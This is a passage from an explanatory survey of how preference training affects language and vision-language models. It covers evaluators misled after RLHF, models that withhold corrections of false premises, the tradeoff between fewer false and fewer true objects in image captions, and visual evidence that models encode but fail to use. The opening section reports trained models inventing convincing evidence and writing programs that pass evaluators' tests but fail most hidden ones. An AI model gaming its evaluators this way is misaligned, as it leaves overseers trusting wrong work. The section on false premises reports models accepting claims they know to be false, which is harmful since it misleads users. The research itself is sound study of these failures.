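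The evaluators approved more answers after training, but the share of correct answers barely changed. The table's last column covers only questions the model got wrong both before and after training.

| Task and reward | Change in approval | Evaluators' error rate | Wrong answers approved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, judgments of similar answers | +6.0 points | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Reading, Chatbot Arena | +9.4 points | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
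| Programming, two simplest tests | +14.3 points | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

False approvals rose by 24.1 points on the reading task with the first reward and by 18.3 points on programming. The evaluators worked at least as long as before on both tasks, and on programming they spent slightly more time and wrote slightly more tests.

Both versions of the reading model invented evidence, but the trained version's was more convincing, and it contradicted itself less. An evaluator cited made-up statistics as a reason to agree with one false answer about academic publishing. The trained programming model wrote programs with fewer helper functions and more tangled logic, so evaluators had to rely on their tests. In one case, its program passed every test the evaluator wrote but only 26.8% of the full set. The starting model's program passed 58.3%, but the evaluator could see its mistake.

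When Wen and colleagues trained the same starting models with a reward for true correctness, the models gave more correct answers and misled the evaluators much less. Inability alone therefore doesn't explain the original results. The models could improve, but the original rewards gave them an easier way to score well.

More of the same feedback would not fix the problem either, because a larger sample gives a more precise estimate of what evaluators approve, including their mistakes. To see what the formula for ideal training does with those mistakes, suppose that evaluators approve 70% of right answers, 30% of clumsy wrong answers and 75% of convincing wrong ones, and that the reward is the approval rate.

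| Answer | Reward | Before training | After, β = 0.1 | After, β = 0.01 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right | 0.70 | 40% | 81% | 5% |
| Wrong and clumsy | 0.30 | 55% | 2% | almost 0% |
| Wrong but convincing | 0.75 | 5% | 17% | 95% |

Light training helps because it mainly removes clumsy errors. Stronger training then replaces right answers with convincing wrong ones, because evaluators rate those slightly higher (0.75 versus 0.70). Collecting more judgments would only confirm that preference. Feedback can fix this only if evaluators rank the right answer higher, which they might do with more time, better tools or a complete set of tests. The programming problems came with 34 tests on average, and the reward for true correctness used all of them.

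The experiment has limits. Even before training, the evaluators judged the reading task poorly, choosing wrongly between two options more than 40% of the time. The programming reward only imitated human judgment, so the programming result is less direct evidence about RLHF. The models are also small by current standards. A stronger model might be right more often, but its mistakes might also be harder to spot.

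Wen and colleagues used a probe to try to detect flawed programs written by their own programming model, but it did little better than guessing. In earlier research, a similar probe had detected flawed programs almost perfectly in a model deliberately trained to write them.

### Corrections that models withhold

A model that can identify a claim as false may also fail to correct it because the rest of the request is about something else. In *Knowing but Not Correcting*, Chen, Lin and colleagues (2026) wrote 300 requests with a false premise, such as a question about the features of Tesla's Model S when it launched in 2008 (it launched in 2012). When asked about the premises directly, eight models corrected between 80% and 99% of them.

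The researchers then put the same requests into ordinary tasks. For example, a user writing a literature review might want formal prose in a particular format and nothing extra. DeepSeek-V3.2, which had corrected the Tesla date when asked directly, now described the 2008 launch as fact. Each model went along with some of the premises it had corrected before, from 19% for Qwen3.5-Plus to 90% for GPT-5.1.

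Those figures overstate how often this would happen in a single conversation, because the researchers tried up to ten versions of each task and counted a premise as accepted if the model accepted it in any of them. In a separate test of six models, which examined the parts of the prompts one at a time, the models accepted 4% to 60% of the premises when all the parts were combined. GPT-5.1 accepted 30%.

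The prompts also discouraged comments, so the models were partly following instructions. That matters because the behavior counts as misalignment only if the user would have preferred the correction, as most people writing a literature review presumably would. A length limit alone also raised acceptance by about 9 points on average, although it did not ask the model to hold anything back.

Since the models corrected the same premises when asked directly, they didn't need new knowledge. In Qwen3.5-9B, the researchers identified a direction in the internal state that separated corrections from compliance. Adding it raised the correction rate from 0% to 58% on premises the model had previously let pass, while an instruction to check facts raised the rate to only 21%. The added direction also lowered accuracy on a general reasoning test from 78% to 61%. Preference training might be a better remedy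 if raters rewarded corrections, but the researchers did not test it, and raters who check only format and length would reward compliance instead.

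## Image captions with fewer false objects and fewer true ones

A model that describes a photograph can also make fewer errors by saying less. Its most studied error is object hallucination, or mentioning an object that isn't in the picture. Omissions are easier to measure in captions than in biographies, because people can list the objects in a photograph beforehand and count how many a caption names.

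### Scoring a caption

Rohrbach, Hendricks and colleagues (2018), in *Object Hallucination in Image Captioning*, introduced the usual measure, CHAIR. Software finds every mention of 80 kinds of everyday objects in a caption and compares them with the labels and captions that people wrote for the same photograph. The main version of the score is

hallucination score = mentions of absent objects ÷ all mentions of objects

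In one example, a model wrote "A woman talking on a cell phone while sitting on a bench", but there was no bench. One of the three objects is false, so the score is 33%. A caption that mentioned only the woman would have scored zero, so researchers also measure coverage, as they do for long answers:

coverage = kinds of objects present that the caption names ÷ all kinds of objects present

Wang, Wang and colleagues (2023) built *AMBER*, a benchmark of 1,004 photographs that measures both hallucination and coverage. They consider an answer ideal if it minimizes hallucination without losing much coverage. How much loss is acceptable depends on the user. Rohrbach and colleagues cite a study in which visually impaired people disagreed about whether they wanted captions to be complete or correct.

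Another weakness of the hallucination score is that it counts repeated mentions. A caption that names a dog, a ball and a nonexistent frisbee scores 33%, but mentioning the dog three more times lowers the score to 17%.

### How four methods choose the better answer

Researchers have used preference training on LLaVA-1.5-7B, an open model from 2023 that connects a vision encoder (a network that turns a picture into numbers) to a language model. The resulting models include RLAIF-V, CHAIR-DPO, CSR and HA-DPO. Researchers trained all four with DPO but used different methods to choose the preferred answers.

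*RLAIF-V* (Yu, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) sampled several answers to the same prompt and split each into single claims. Another open model then judged each claim by answering a yes-or-no question about the picture. In each pair of answers, the preferred one was the one with fewer rejected claims. *RLAIF-V* also balanced the pairs so that preferred and rejected answers had nearly the same average length.

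CHAIR-DPO uses the hallucination score directly. In *Mitigating Hallucinations in Multimodal LLMs via Object-aware Preference Optimization*, Compagnoni, Caffagni and colleagues (2025) sampled two answers, used an object detector to list the objects in the picture, and preferred the answer with the lower score, discarding ties.

In *Calibrated Self-Rewarding Vision Language Models* (CSR), Zhou, Fan and colleagues (2024) had the model build answers one sentence at a time. They scored each sentence by combining the probability the model gave it with its similarity to the picture, as measured by a separate model, CLIP. The answer with the highest total score became the preferred one, and the one with the lowest became the rejected one.

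For HA-DPO, described in *Beyond Hallucinations*, Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2023) gave GPT-4 the model's description of a picture and detailed human annotations of the same picture. GPT-4 corrected the false statements, then rewrote both the original and the corrected description in the same style so that the model would not simply learn to imitate GPT-4's writing.

None of these methods checks directly whether an answer leaves out an object. RLAIF-V's rule scores an answer with five true claims the same as one with fifteen, and higher than one with fifteen true claims and one false claim.

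### Lower hallucination scores and lower coverage

In *Say Less, Hallucinate Less?*, Lee (2026) asked the four models for detailed descriptions of 500 photographs from COCO, a standard collection of everyday scenes. The combined score in the table is F1, which balances coverage against the share of named object types that are actually present.

| Model | Hallucination score | Coverage | Combined score | Words per caption |
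|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5-7B, no further training | 14.4% | 80.5% | 76.9 | 90 |
| RLAIF-V | 3.4% | 68.4% | 78.7 | 93 |
| CHAIR-DPO | 3.9% | 65.1% | 76.5 | 78 |
| CSR | 5.5% | 66.0% | 75.7 | 75 |
| HA-DPO | 12.1% | 76.2% | 77.3 | 84 |

All four models had lower hallucination scores and lower coverage than the starting model. None of the changes in the combined score was statistically significant, although RLAIF-V's 1.8-point gain came very close. On a second set of 500 COCO photographs, RLAIF-V gained only 0.5 points, and CSR did significantly worse than the starting model.

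On average, the starting model's captions named about 2.4 kinds of objects that were present and 0.8 that were not. After RLAIF-V, they named 2.0 that were present and 0.2 that were not. About two-thirds of the objects no longer named were false, and one-third were real.

Lee found a similar pattern in yes-or-no questions about whether an object was in a picture. On one set of questions, RLAIF-V answered "yes" less often than the starting model (33.5% versus 40.6%) and was less accurate (82.8% versus 88.4%). When Lee adjusted the starting model to answer "yes" as rarely as RLAIF-V, its accuracy changed by almost the same amount.

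### Making the starting model stop earlier

Longer captions tend to contain more false objects, so a model can lower its hallucination score by stopping sooner. Lee measured how much of each model's improvement could be reproduced by ending the starting model's captions sooner, without training it.

At every step, a language model chooses between another piece of text and a special token that ends the answer. Adding a bonus to the end token's score makes the model stop earlier. With a bonus of 3, for example, a caption ends as soon as the end token is at least one-twentieth as probable as the best alternative. The test had four steps:

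1. Generate an ordinary caption for each photograph with the starting model, always taking the most probable next token.
2. Choose a bonus and cut each caption at the first point where the end token would have won. The words before the cut stay the same, so this gives exactly the caption that the model would have written with the bonus.
3. Adjust the bonus until the starting model's coverage matches that of the preference-trained model. Lee chose the bonus on half of the photographs and used the other half for the comparison, repeating this with several random splits.
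4. Compare the two hallucination scores at equal coverage.

RLAIF-V lowered the score from 14.39% to 3.39%, a gain of 11.00 points. When the starting model stopped early enough to match its coverage, it scored about 7.65%. Stopping early therefore gained

14.39 − 7.65 = 6.74 points

which is 61% of 11.00. The other 4.26 points remained.

On the first set of photographs, stopping early reproduced 77% of the gain for CHAIR-DPO and 86% for CSR. On the second set, it reproduced 58% for RLAIF-V, 61% for CHAIR-DPO and 74% for CSR. The shares varied more on AMBER, where stopping early reproduced only 20% of the gain for RLAIF-V but all of it for CSR. RLAIF-V lost only 1.8 points of coverage there, so the starting model had to stop only slightly earlier to match its coverage.

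The test doesn't show that the trained models learned to stop early. RLAIF-V wrote 93 words per caption, whereas the starting model's shortened captions averaged 52. RLAIF-V used more words to describe fewer kinds of objects, so comparing captions of equal length would have missed most of the effect. When Lee matched word count instead of coverage, stopping early reproduced at most 24% of any model's gain.

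### Longer captions about the same objects

Lee then ran the reverse test, penalizing the end token so that the preference-trained models would write longer captions. If the models had left out objects only because they stopped too soon, the longer captions should have included those objects.

They recovered only 2% of the lost coverage for RLAIF-V, 4% for CSR and 9% for CHAIR-DPO, excluding settings at which many captions ran to the length limit. Between 94% and 96% of the added mentions repeated a kind of object that the caption had already named. For example, after mentioning a person, a tie and a cake, RLAIF-V added a sentence about a bride and groom enjoying their cake.

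CHAIR-DPO's result is the most informative because its captions grew from 78 to 117 words. RLAIF-V's captions grew only from 93 to 98 words, so they had little room for anything new. HA-DPO had lost much less coverage and recovered 58% of that loss.

On the first set of photographs, the starting model's captions included 47% to 48% of the kinds of objects that RLAIF-V, CHAIR-DPO and CSR missed. The starting model's limits in recognizing objects can't explain why the trained models left out the ones it named, although some of its correct mentions may have been lucky guesses. Lee took only the most probable caption from each model, so the trained models might still mention some of the missing objects in other samples.

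### What remains at equal coverage

Naming fewer objects explained only part of the improvement. At equal coverage on the two COCO sets, RLAIF-V's hallucination score was 4.3 and 5.0 points lower than the starting model's. CHAIR-DPO's was 2.4 and 4.6 points lower, and CSR's was 1.3 and 2.5 points lower, though the 1.3-point difference was not quite statistically significant. HA-DPO no longer had a measurable advantage.

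RLAIF-V also became better at using the picture to separate real objects from false ones. Lee took the starting model's captions and measured how likely each trained model was to write the object words in them. RLAIF-V typically made words for real objects about 15 times less likely and words for false objects about 1,000 times less likely, a ratio of roughly 67 to 1. When Lee replaced each photograph with an unrelated one, the ratio fell to about 2.3 to 1, so most of the difference depended on what was in the picture.

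The other three models made real objects less than twice as likely as false ones, and the right photograph didn't increase the difference. They may have learned mainly which objects are risky to mention in general. The experiment also can't show whether RLAIF-V's advantage came from better vision or from better use of the information the vision encoder already provided.

A better way of shortening descriptions might reproduce more of the gains. When Lee asked the starting model for a brief description, its hallucination score on AMBER was 6.1%, compared with 7.0% when it stopped early at the same coverage. The brief descriptions still had higher coverage than those of any preference-trained model, so they can't be compared directly with RLAIF-V's. But they suggest that the 4.3 to 5.0 points may overstate how much of RLAIF-V's improvement came from something other than suppression.

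### Putting the missing objects back

Lee also tried to restore the lost objects without more training. The starting model and the preference-trained model each describe the same photograph. If only the starting model names an object, and the probability it assigns to the object's name is above a threshold, the method adds a sentence such as "There is also a handbag in the image" to the preference-trained model's caption. The threshold for RLAIF-V was about 28%. Lee set the thresholds on the first 500 photographs and tested them on the second 500.

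The table counts each kind of object only once per caption, so repetition can't lower the share of false objects.

| Model | Coverage: before | Coverage: after | False objects: before | False objects: after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RLAIF-V | 66.4% | 79.2% | 8.4% | 21.6% |
| CHAIR-DPO | 64.6% | 79.5% | 7.6% | 25.0% |
| CSR | 64.7% | 79.7% | 12.2% | 25.8% |

The starting model had 80.1% coverage and 26.9% false objects. The restored captions nearly matched its coverage with fewer false objects, but they lost most of the gains from preference training. Between 55% and 59% of the added objects were not in the pictures. For one photograph in the first set, which showed a truck, RLAIF-V had named none of the 80 kinds of objects. The method correctly added the truck, but it also added a car and a fire hydrant that weren't there.

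When the starting model stopped slightly early to match the restored coverage, only RLAIF-V kept a clear advantage, of 3.1 points. Restoring about half of the lost coverage worked better, giving RLAIF-V a clear advantage of 5.4 points and CHAIR-DPO one of 4.4. The starting model's confidence is therefore a useful but weak guide to which objects are real. A method that checked each candidate object against the picture could presumably do better.

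### Other methods and larger models

Lee studied one older model with 7 billion parameters, using everyday photographs and a single prompt for the main comparisons. The tests counted objects but not errors about their colors or positions. Lee also excluded POVID, another preference-trained version of LLaVA, because it had not lowered coverage. Its hallucination score had improved by only 0.7 points. The results therefore cover only four models, and other methods may not lower coverage as much.

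Many papers make this hard to check. The main results for RLAIF-V and CSR did not include caption coverage. Compagnoni and colleagues reported it for CHAIR-DPO and compared their method with others on AMBER. All the models in this table started from LLaVA-1.5-7B.

| Training | Hallucination score | Coverage |
|---|---|---|
| None | 7.6% | 51.7% |
| CHAIR-DPO, β = 0.5 | 3.8% | 48.7% |
| CHAIR-DPO, β = 0.2 | 3.0% | 46.6% |
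| REVERSE | 4.0% | 26.9% |
| mDPO | 4.4% | 52.4% |
| MFPO | 4.1% | 55.7% |

REVERSE and MFPO have almost the same hallucination score, but MFPO's captions mention more than twice as many of the objects in the images. MFPO's coverage rose, so ending captions early can't explain its hallucination score. Both mDPO and MFPO add a preference term that involves the image, which may help the model rely more on the picture. For CHAIR-DPO, a weaker drift penalty (a smaller β) lowered both hallucination and coverage.

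A newer study, *Beyond Seeing* (2026), found a smaller loss of true details. Preference training lowered the hallucination score on AMBER from 7.7% to between 5.2% and 5.6%, while coverage fell by one or two points. The paper recommends comparing captions of the same image to see whether a method removed only false details or also left out true ones.

Larger models can also learn to say less. *ClaimDiff-RL* (2026) used GRPO to train all of Qwen3-VL-32B except its vision encoder. When a judge model gave each caption a single grade, false claims fell quickly, but the captions became much shorter and left out more facts.

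The researchers then asked the judge to list the differences between the model's caption and a reference caption, and to check each one against the image. An omission could count as an error, just as a false claim could. One version of the reward was

1 − weighted errors ÷ (largest weight × number of differences)

where more serious errors had larger weights. With this reward, false claims fell steadily without a large increase in missing facts. The researchers also penalized frequent use of phrases like "possibly" and "might be", because a model could otherwise avoid errors by being vague.

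Other recent methods reward coverage directly. *CCCaption* (2026) uses separate rewards for completeness and correctness. *BalCapRL* (2026) argues that these two rewards are not enough, since a caption can be complete and correct but awkward to read or not very useful.

The tradeoff also appears in methods that change how a model generates text without changing its weights. In *Does Playing it Safe Count as Faithfulness?*, Fazli, Mansouri and colleagues (2026) tested six of these methods. Hallucination and coverage mostly rose and fell together, although two of the methods reduced hallucination on COCO photographs while preserving coverage. *SAGE* (2026) reports that another such method also reduced hallucination while preserving coverage on AMBER.

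Some stronger models do better on both measures. In the original AMBER tests, LLaVA-1.5 had a hallucination score of 7.8% and coverage of 51.0%, while GPT-4V had 4.6% and 67.1%. *Why LVLMs Are More Prone to Hallucinations in Longer Responses* (2025) reports 6.6% and 71.8% for Qwen2-VL. But Qwen2-VL mentions more objects, which gives it more chances to make a mistake, and 50.3% of its captions contained at least one false object, compared with 36.4% for LLaVA-1.5.

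## Visual details that are encoded but not used, or never encoded

RLAIF-V became better at distinguishing real objects from false ones, but Lee could not tell whether its vision had improved or it made better use of what its vision encoder already provided. The difference affects what feedback can fix. If a model encodes a traffic light as red but still answers "green", training only has to change how the model uses that information. If the model never encoded the color, rewarding right answers can do little more than improve its guesses.

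### From picture to answer

A vision-language model usually has three parts. The vision encoder divides a picture into small patches and turns each one into a list of numbers. The projector, often a two-layer network, converts these lists into the form that the language model uses for words. The language model reads the converted lists, called visual tokens, followed by the question, and writes an answer.

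A visual detail can get lost at any step between the picture and the answer. The first LLaVA model shrinks each picture to 224 by 224 pixels, so small print can become illegible before it reaches the encoder. The encoder can give two visibly different pictures almost the same numbers. The projector can pass on a feature in a form that the language model hasn't learned to connect with any word. The detail can also reach the language model and have no effect on the answer. *Persistent Representational Misalignment Induces Vision-Language Model Failures* (Gideoni, Gelberg and colleagues, 2026) mentions the example of a three-legged chicken. Models get the number of legs wrong, perhaps because they rely on knowing that chickens normally have two.

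### Looking for the right color inside the model

Veikherman, Ventura and colleagues (2026), in *Encoded but Unused*, estimated how many wrong answers come from this last kind of failure. They used 6,074 photographs in which people had marked the objects and listed their attributes. They asked two models, LLaVA-1.6-7B and Qwen2.5-VL-7B, to choose an object's color, material or shape from a fixed list of options, such as eleven colors.

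The researchers' probe relies on the order in which the language model reads its input. The visual tokens come before the question, and each token can draw only on what precedes it, so their internal states contain information from the picture alone. At every layer, the researchers passed these states through the language model's output layer, which normally scores candidates for the next word. In a patch that shows a red traffic light, "red" should rank above the other colors. The score for a patch is

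attribute evidence = competing color words that rank below the right one ÷ all competing color words

If "red" outranks eight of the ten other colors, the patch scores 0.8. Averaging the scores of the patches inside the object gives one number per layer, and a small classifier uses the numbers from all layers to predict whether the object has that color.

The model also has to find the traffic light so that it reports the light's color rather than a nearby car's. A second classifier tested whether it did. Its best version measured how strongly the model attended from the object's name in the question to image patches inside the object rather than outside it. With both classifiers combined, a true attribute scored higher than a false one about 95% of the time for LLaVA and 91% for Qwen.

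Veikherman and colleagues counted an error as encoded but unused if both classifiers detected their targets. By this measure, 84.4% of LLaVA's errors and 70.0% of Qwen's were failures to use visual evidence the model had encoded.

The probe can miss evidence, and it can also find evidence that isn't there. To allow for this, let u be the true share of errors in which the model had encoded the evidence, and let n be the probability that the probe finds nothing when there is nothing to find. Errors without encoded evidence make up 1 − u of the total, and the probe finds nothing in a fraction n of them. It may also find nothing in some of the others, so

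share of errors where the probe finds nothing ≥ n × (1 − u)

Rearranging gives a lower bound:

u ≥ 1 − (share of errors where the probe finds nothing ÷ n)

Nobody can measure n directly, because nobody knows which errors lack the evidence. The researchers instead added noise to the object in each picture and measured how often the probe then found nothing. Using this rate in place of n gave lower bounds of 77.5% for LLaVA and 61.0% for Qwen. LLaVA's figures imply that the probe found nothing in about 69% of the noisy pictures.

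This works only if the probe finds nothing at least as often in clear pictures with missing evidence as in noisy ones, which may not be true. The probe could partly rely on the type of object, which is visible in a clear picture but hidden by noise. Fire hydrants, for example, are often red. If n were 40% instead of 69%, LLaVA's lower bound would drop to 61%. Some of the errors may also be reasonable answers, because the researchers merged many labels into a few, counting "beige" as white and "octagonal" as triangular, for example.

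They then tried to make the models use the evidence by increasing the attention from the question's words to patches inside the object. At every layer, they multiplied these attention weights by about 7.4 before rescaling. This corrected 25.2% of the errors where the probe had found evidence and 12% of those where it had not, but it also turned about 5% of right answers into wrong ones.

The difference between 25.2% and 12% supports the diagnosis. But about three-quarters of the supposedly fixable errors remained even after the researchers told the model where to look. Many of these details may be encoded but hard for the model to access. If so, it would rarely produce a right answer for preference training to reward.

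### Answers that stay the same when the evidence disappears

Zhang (2026), in *The Visual Insensitivity Gap*, tested whether models' outputs depend on the relevant visual evidence. Zhang used software to locate and blur the object each question asked about, then compared the model's next-token probabilities before and after. Across six models and three benchmarks, blurring the object barely changed the probabilities for 40% to 97% of the questions. When Zhang blurred the whole picture instead, that share fell to 6% for the one model tested, so that model did generally use its visual input.

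A model can be right to give the same answer after a picture is blurred. A blurred bus still looks like a bus, and if the picture never contained a spoon, "no" is still the right answer when the model is asked whether there is one. Zhang therefore checked whether the encoders had captured the blur at all, using 83 questions on which blurring had barely affected the output of Qwen3-VL-8B. Probes trained on each model's encoder distinguished blurred pictures from clear ones 72% to 79% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing, but only 2% to 11% of the models' answers changed.

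So the encoders' output reflected a change that usually did not affect the answer. This is weaker evidence than the color probe provides, because an encoding can contain the information that something is blurry without containing what it is. Zhang also subtracts the share of changed answers from the probe's accuracy and reports a gap of 66 to 71 points, but a probe that guessed at random would already produce a gap of about 40.

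Whether the model ignored the blurred region also predicted errors poorly on some benchmarks. On POPE, which asks whether an object is present, Qwen3-VL got 10.5% of the questions wrong in the fifth of the test where blurring had the least effect and none wrong in the fifth where it had the most. On MMVP, a set of difficult visual questions, the pattern reversed, with an error rate of 15% where blurring had the least effect and 25% where it had the most.

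### Recognizing the moth but not knowing where it lives

Some questions about pictures also require outside knowledge. *Failing to See or Failing to Know?* (Vo, Vazhentsev and colleagues, 2026) describes a model that recognized a pale tussock moth but gave its native region as the East Coast of North America, when the moth is native to Europe and Asia. A better vision encoder would not have corrected this answer.

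The researchers tested four models on questions about photographs of plants and animals and pictures of celebrities, landmarks, logos and paintings. They excluded questions that any of the models could answer without the picture. To check recognition, they asked whether the picture showed the subject, giving its correct name, and then repeated the question with three wrong names. If a model recognized the subject but had answered the original question incorrectly, they asked the original question again with the name included. The table shows the range across the four models, as shares of all questions.

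| Outcome | Plants and animals | Celebrities, landmarks, logos and paintings |
|---|---|---|
| Did not recognize the subject | 6.4–26.4% | 9.2–22.7% |
| Recognized it, but needed the name to answer correctly | 13.0–21.3% | 14.4–21.0% |
| Recognized it, but was wrong even with the name | 50.7–63.8% | 36.8–37.7% |

The last row is the largest in both columns, so most of these errors were not failures to recognize the subject. Some of the facts may still be in the models, since WikiProfile found that models often fail direct questions about facts they have encoded. The recognition test was fairly easy. A model can confirm a moth's name without being able to produce it, and a model answering yes or no at random would pass one time in 16.

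Vo and colleagues also trained probes to predict the type of failure before the model answered. Depending on the prediction, GPT-5 then repaired the image, identified the subject, put its name into the question or supplied relevant facts. Accuracy rose by 31 to 39 percentage points, but much of this gain came from the facts GPT-5 supplied, so it doesn't show that the predictions were accurate. The probes could barely tell whether the model could recall a fact when given the subject's name, scoring 53.5 compared with 49.8 for random guessing.

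### When the encoder is the limit

Veikherman and colleagues' estimates cover two 7-billion-parameter models and questions about the color, material or shape of a single object. They note that counting and spatial relations, such as whether a cat is to the left of a dog, would require a different kind of probe. The encoder may be responsible for more of the errors on those questions.

MMVP was designed to expose such limits. Its questions concern pairs of pictures that look different to people but that CLIP, a widely used vision encoder, represents almost identically. Suppose an encoder gave exactly the same numbers for both pictures in a pair, and the right answer was "left" for one and "right" for the other. The language model would then answer "left" with the same probability, p, for both pictures. Its chance of getting both right would be p(1 − p), which is at most 25% no matter how the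 language model is changed.

Real encodings are similar rather than identical, so a better language model may still be able to tell the pictures apart. *RL makes MLLMs see better than SFT* (Song, Yun and colleagues, 2026) tested language models of several sizes with the same type of encoder. The MMVP score rose from 28.0% with a 0.5-billion-parameter language model to 59.3% with a 7-billion-parameter one. The smaller model was probably missing differences that its encoder had at least partly recorded. The comparison isn't clean, because the researchers trained the encoder together with each language model.

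With a 3-billion-parameter language model, replacing the smallest encoder (86 million parameters) with the largest (1 billion) also raised the average score by 10.6 points on questions about text and charts, 4.5 points on vision-centered questions, and only 1.9 points on questions that depended mainly on knowledge.

Simple geometry is a less certain case. Vision-language models can have trouble telling whether two circles overlap, and Gideoni and colleagues attribute many such failures to poor translation between visual and verbal representations rather than to poor vision. They report that a model can fail to recognize a concept that its encoder and language model each represent, if that concept was missing from the paired data used to connect them. Training on examples that pair the picture with the word may be enough to fix these failures.

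They also compared analogies such as king is to queen as man is to woman. Text models placed the right fourth concept among their top ten guesses more than 75% of the time, while vision models did so less than 45% of the time. The researchers take this as evidence that making models larger will not by itself align the two kinds of representation. But many of the analogies involve concepts that are hard to show in a picture, such as countries and capitals, so the results provide little evidence about how models represent overlapping circles.

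### Training the encoder with preferences

Song and colleagues examined whether preference training can improve the encoder itself. They connected SigLIP2 encoders to Qwen2.5 language models and gave each combination ordinary supervised training on about 3 million examples. They then trained two copies of each model further, using the same 20,000 preference pairs. One copy had more supervised training on the preferred answers, and the other had DPO on the preferred and rejected answers. Both methods updated all the weights, including the encoder's.

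With a 3-billion-parameter language model and the second-smallest encoder, the DPO version scored 4.2 points higher on text and charts and 2.4 points higher on vision-centered questions. It scored only about 0.3 points higher on knowledge questions, which fits the evidence that preference feedback teaches models few new facts. A single chart benchmark accounted for about 60% of the gain on text and charts, and nearly all of the vision-centered gain came from MMVP and a test of depth and distance.

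Part of this advantage may reflect damage from the supervised training. On MMLU, a multiple-choice exam with no pictures, a DPO model with a 1.5-billion-parameter language model scored 46.8% and its supervised counterpart 34.7%, a difference that better vision can't explain. When training used only pairs with short preferred answers, which suit supervised training better, DPO's advantage with a 3-billion-parameter language model fell from 3.3 points to 0.1 on text and charts but stayed at 2.2 points on vision-centered tests. With the 1.5-billion-parameter model, the advantage on vision-centered tests fell from 2.9 points to 1.3.

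Song and colleagues tested the encoder more directly by removing the language model, freezing the visual components and training a simple classifier to identify the objects in ImageNet photographs. In two setups, accuracy was 1.8 and 2.0 points higher after DPO than after supervised training. DPO also produced slightly better results when the classifier had to label each part of a scene. An experiment with GRPO on another model found similar differences of about 2 points on both tests.

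These comparisons show that DPO produced a better encoder than supervised training did, but they don't show that it improved on the encoder the model had beforehand. ImageNet accuracy rose with the amount of DPO data but not with the amount of supervised data, which is one sign that DPO did improve the encoder.

The researchers also compared the trained encoders with the original. They connected each one to a new language model and kept the encoder frozen while training the rest. The full procedure, which they call PIVOT, is supervised training followed by DPO.

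| Encoder | Average of 16 benchmarks | Text and charts | Vision-centered | MMVP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original SigLIP2 | 52.4 | 46.6 | 50.6 | 36.0 |
| Supervised training only | 54.6 | 52.2 | 51.7 | 36.3 |
| PIVOT | 55.6 | 53.9 | 52.4 | 38.3 |

PIVOT raised the average by 3.2 points, but supervised training alone raised it by 2.2. On MMVP, nearly all of the improvement appeared only with DPO, but MMVP has just 300 questions, so a difference of 2 points could easily be chance. If the effect is real, it would be the most interesting result for perception.

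The encoder may not account for all of the gain, either, because the researchers also reused the first layer of the trained projector. In a separate comparison, a PIVOT encoder with a new projector averaged 52.4, the same as the original encoder. Its scores for the four types of questions are also the same as the original's but in a different order, so this may be a mistake in the table. If it isn't, the gain came from the projector.

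### What the gradients show

Song and colleagues propose that DPO's advantage comes from its gradients, which determine how each training step changes the model. For individual examples, they calculated how strongly the loss would change the encoder's output for each patch. DPO's largest gradients were concentrated on the parts of the picture relevant to the question, while those from supervised training were more scattered.

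The DPO loss suggests why. Its gradient is proportional to

gradient of log new(l) − gradient of log new(w)

where w is the preferred answer and l is the rejected one. In one of the examples, both answers confirm that there are curtains on the window, but one describes a floral pattern and the other says the curtains are white. The shared words affect the encoder in similar ways, so their contributions largely cancel. What remains depends mostly on the curtains' appearance. Supervised training has no second answer to subtract, so every word in the preferred answer contributes.

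The maps are only illustrations, and a large gradient in the right place doesn't guarantee a better encoder. When the prompt asked for a detailed description of the whole picture, both methods spread their gradients across it, so preference pairs for long captions may do less to improve how well the encoder handles any particular detail.

The researchers acknowledge that their comparison favors DPO in one respect, because DPO also trains on the rejected answers. The amount of data alone doesn't explain the result, since DPO with 3,000 pairs scored 60.4 on average and supervised training with 40,000 examples scored 59.5. But a rejected answer can provide information that additional preferred answers would not. A fairer comparison would let supervised training learn from the rejected answers too. This imbalance weakens the claim that reinforcement learning is inherently better than supervised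 training. It matters less for whether preference data can improve an encoder, because rejected answers are a normal part of that data.

### Better answers from a frozen encoder

Many methods freeze the encoder, including three of the seven open-source projects for reinforcement learning with vision-language models that Song and colleagues list. One of the three, LLaVA-RLHF, uses PPO. Its released model scored 3.2 points higher on text and charts than a supervised version that Song and colleagues trained, and 1.3 points higher on vision-centered questions. The reward came from a larger vision-language model, so the comparison doesn't isolate the training method. Still, a model can evidently get better at reading charts without changes to its encoder. ClaimDiff-RL also improved captions with a frozen encoder.

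If most errors about color and material occur because the model encodes the visual evidence but does not use it, training the language model alone could correct many of them. Higher scores on visual questions are therefore not enough to show that a model's vision has improved.

Some methods specifically train the model to rely on the picture. Fu, Huangfu and colleagues (2025), in *CHiP*, added a second kind of preference to DPO. It keeps the preferred answer w the same and compares two pictures, the original m and a version m′ with heavy noise:

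−log σ( β log(new(w | m)/old(w | m)) − β log(new(w | m′)/old(w | m′)) )

If training raises the answer's probability equally for both pictures, the two terms cancel and the loss doesn't change. The model can lower the loss only by making the answer more likely with the clear picture than with the noisy one. This discourages answers that don't depend on the picture. But the pictures differ so much that the model could lower the loss without learning to detect fine details.

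On one test of object hallucination, CHiP reduced the share of LLaVA-1.6 responses with false objects by 65% and outperformed ordinary DPO. CHiP also adds preference terms for individual phrases and tokens, so the picture comparison is not responsible for the whole gain. Fu and colleagues found that CHiP brought the representations of pictures and accurate descriptions closer together. They measured this inside the language model, so the change could come from better use of the same visual information rather than a better encoder.

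### What must be trainable

If the encoder has recorded a detail, feedback can fix the failure by training the language model, or by training the projector if the problem is in how it converts the encoder's output for the language model. Otherwise, the encoder's weights must be trainable. A frozen encoder's output for a given picture never changes, so no reward can teach the model to distinguish two pictures that the encoder represents identically. If shrinking the picture has already erased the small print, even a trainable encoder can't recover it, and the model needs a higher-resolution input.

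The feedback must also depend on the missing detail. Pairs of answers that disagree about which way a dog is facing can train the encoder to represent direction, but pairs that differ only in length or tone can't, even if every weight in the model can change.

More feedback can make a model worse even when the encoder is unfrozen. When Song and colleagues increased the number of DPO pairs from 20,000 to 150,000 without adjusting the other settings, the average score fell from 61.0 to 54.7, and the score on text and charts fell from 62.6 to 50.1.

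## Reasoning problems the original model does not solve

A frozen encoder limits what a vision-language model can learn to see. Researchers disagree about whether a language model's starting abilities similarly limit its reasoning. Reinforcement learning with correctness rewards clearly makes models better at math and programming, but it may either teach them to solve new kinds of problems or only make them more reliable on problems they could already solve given enough attempts.

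### Before and after training, with many attempts

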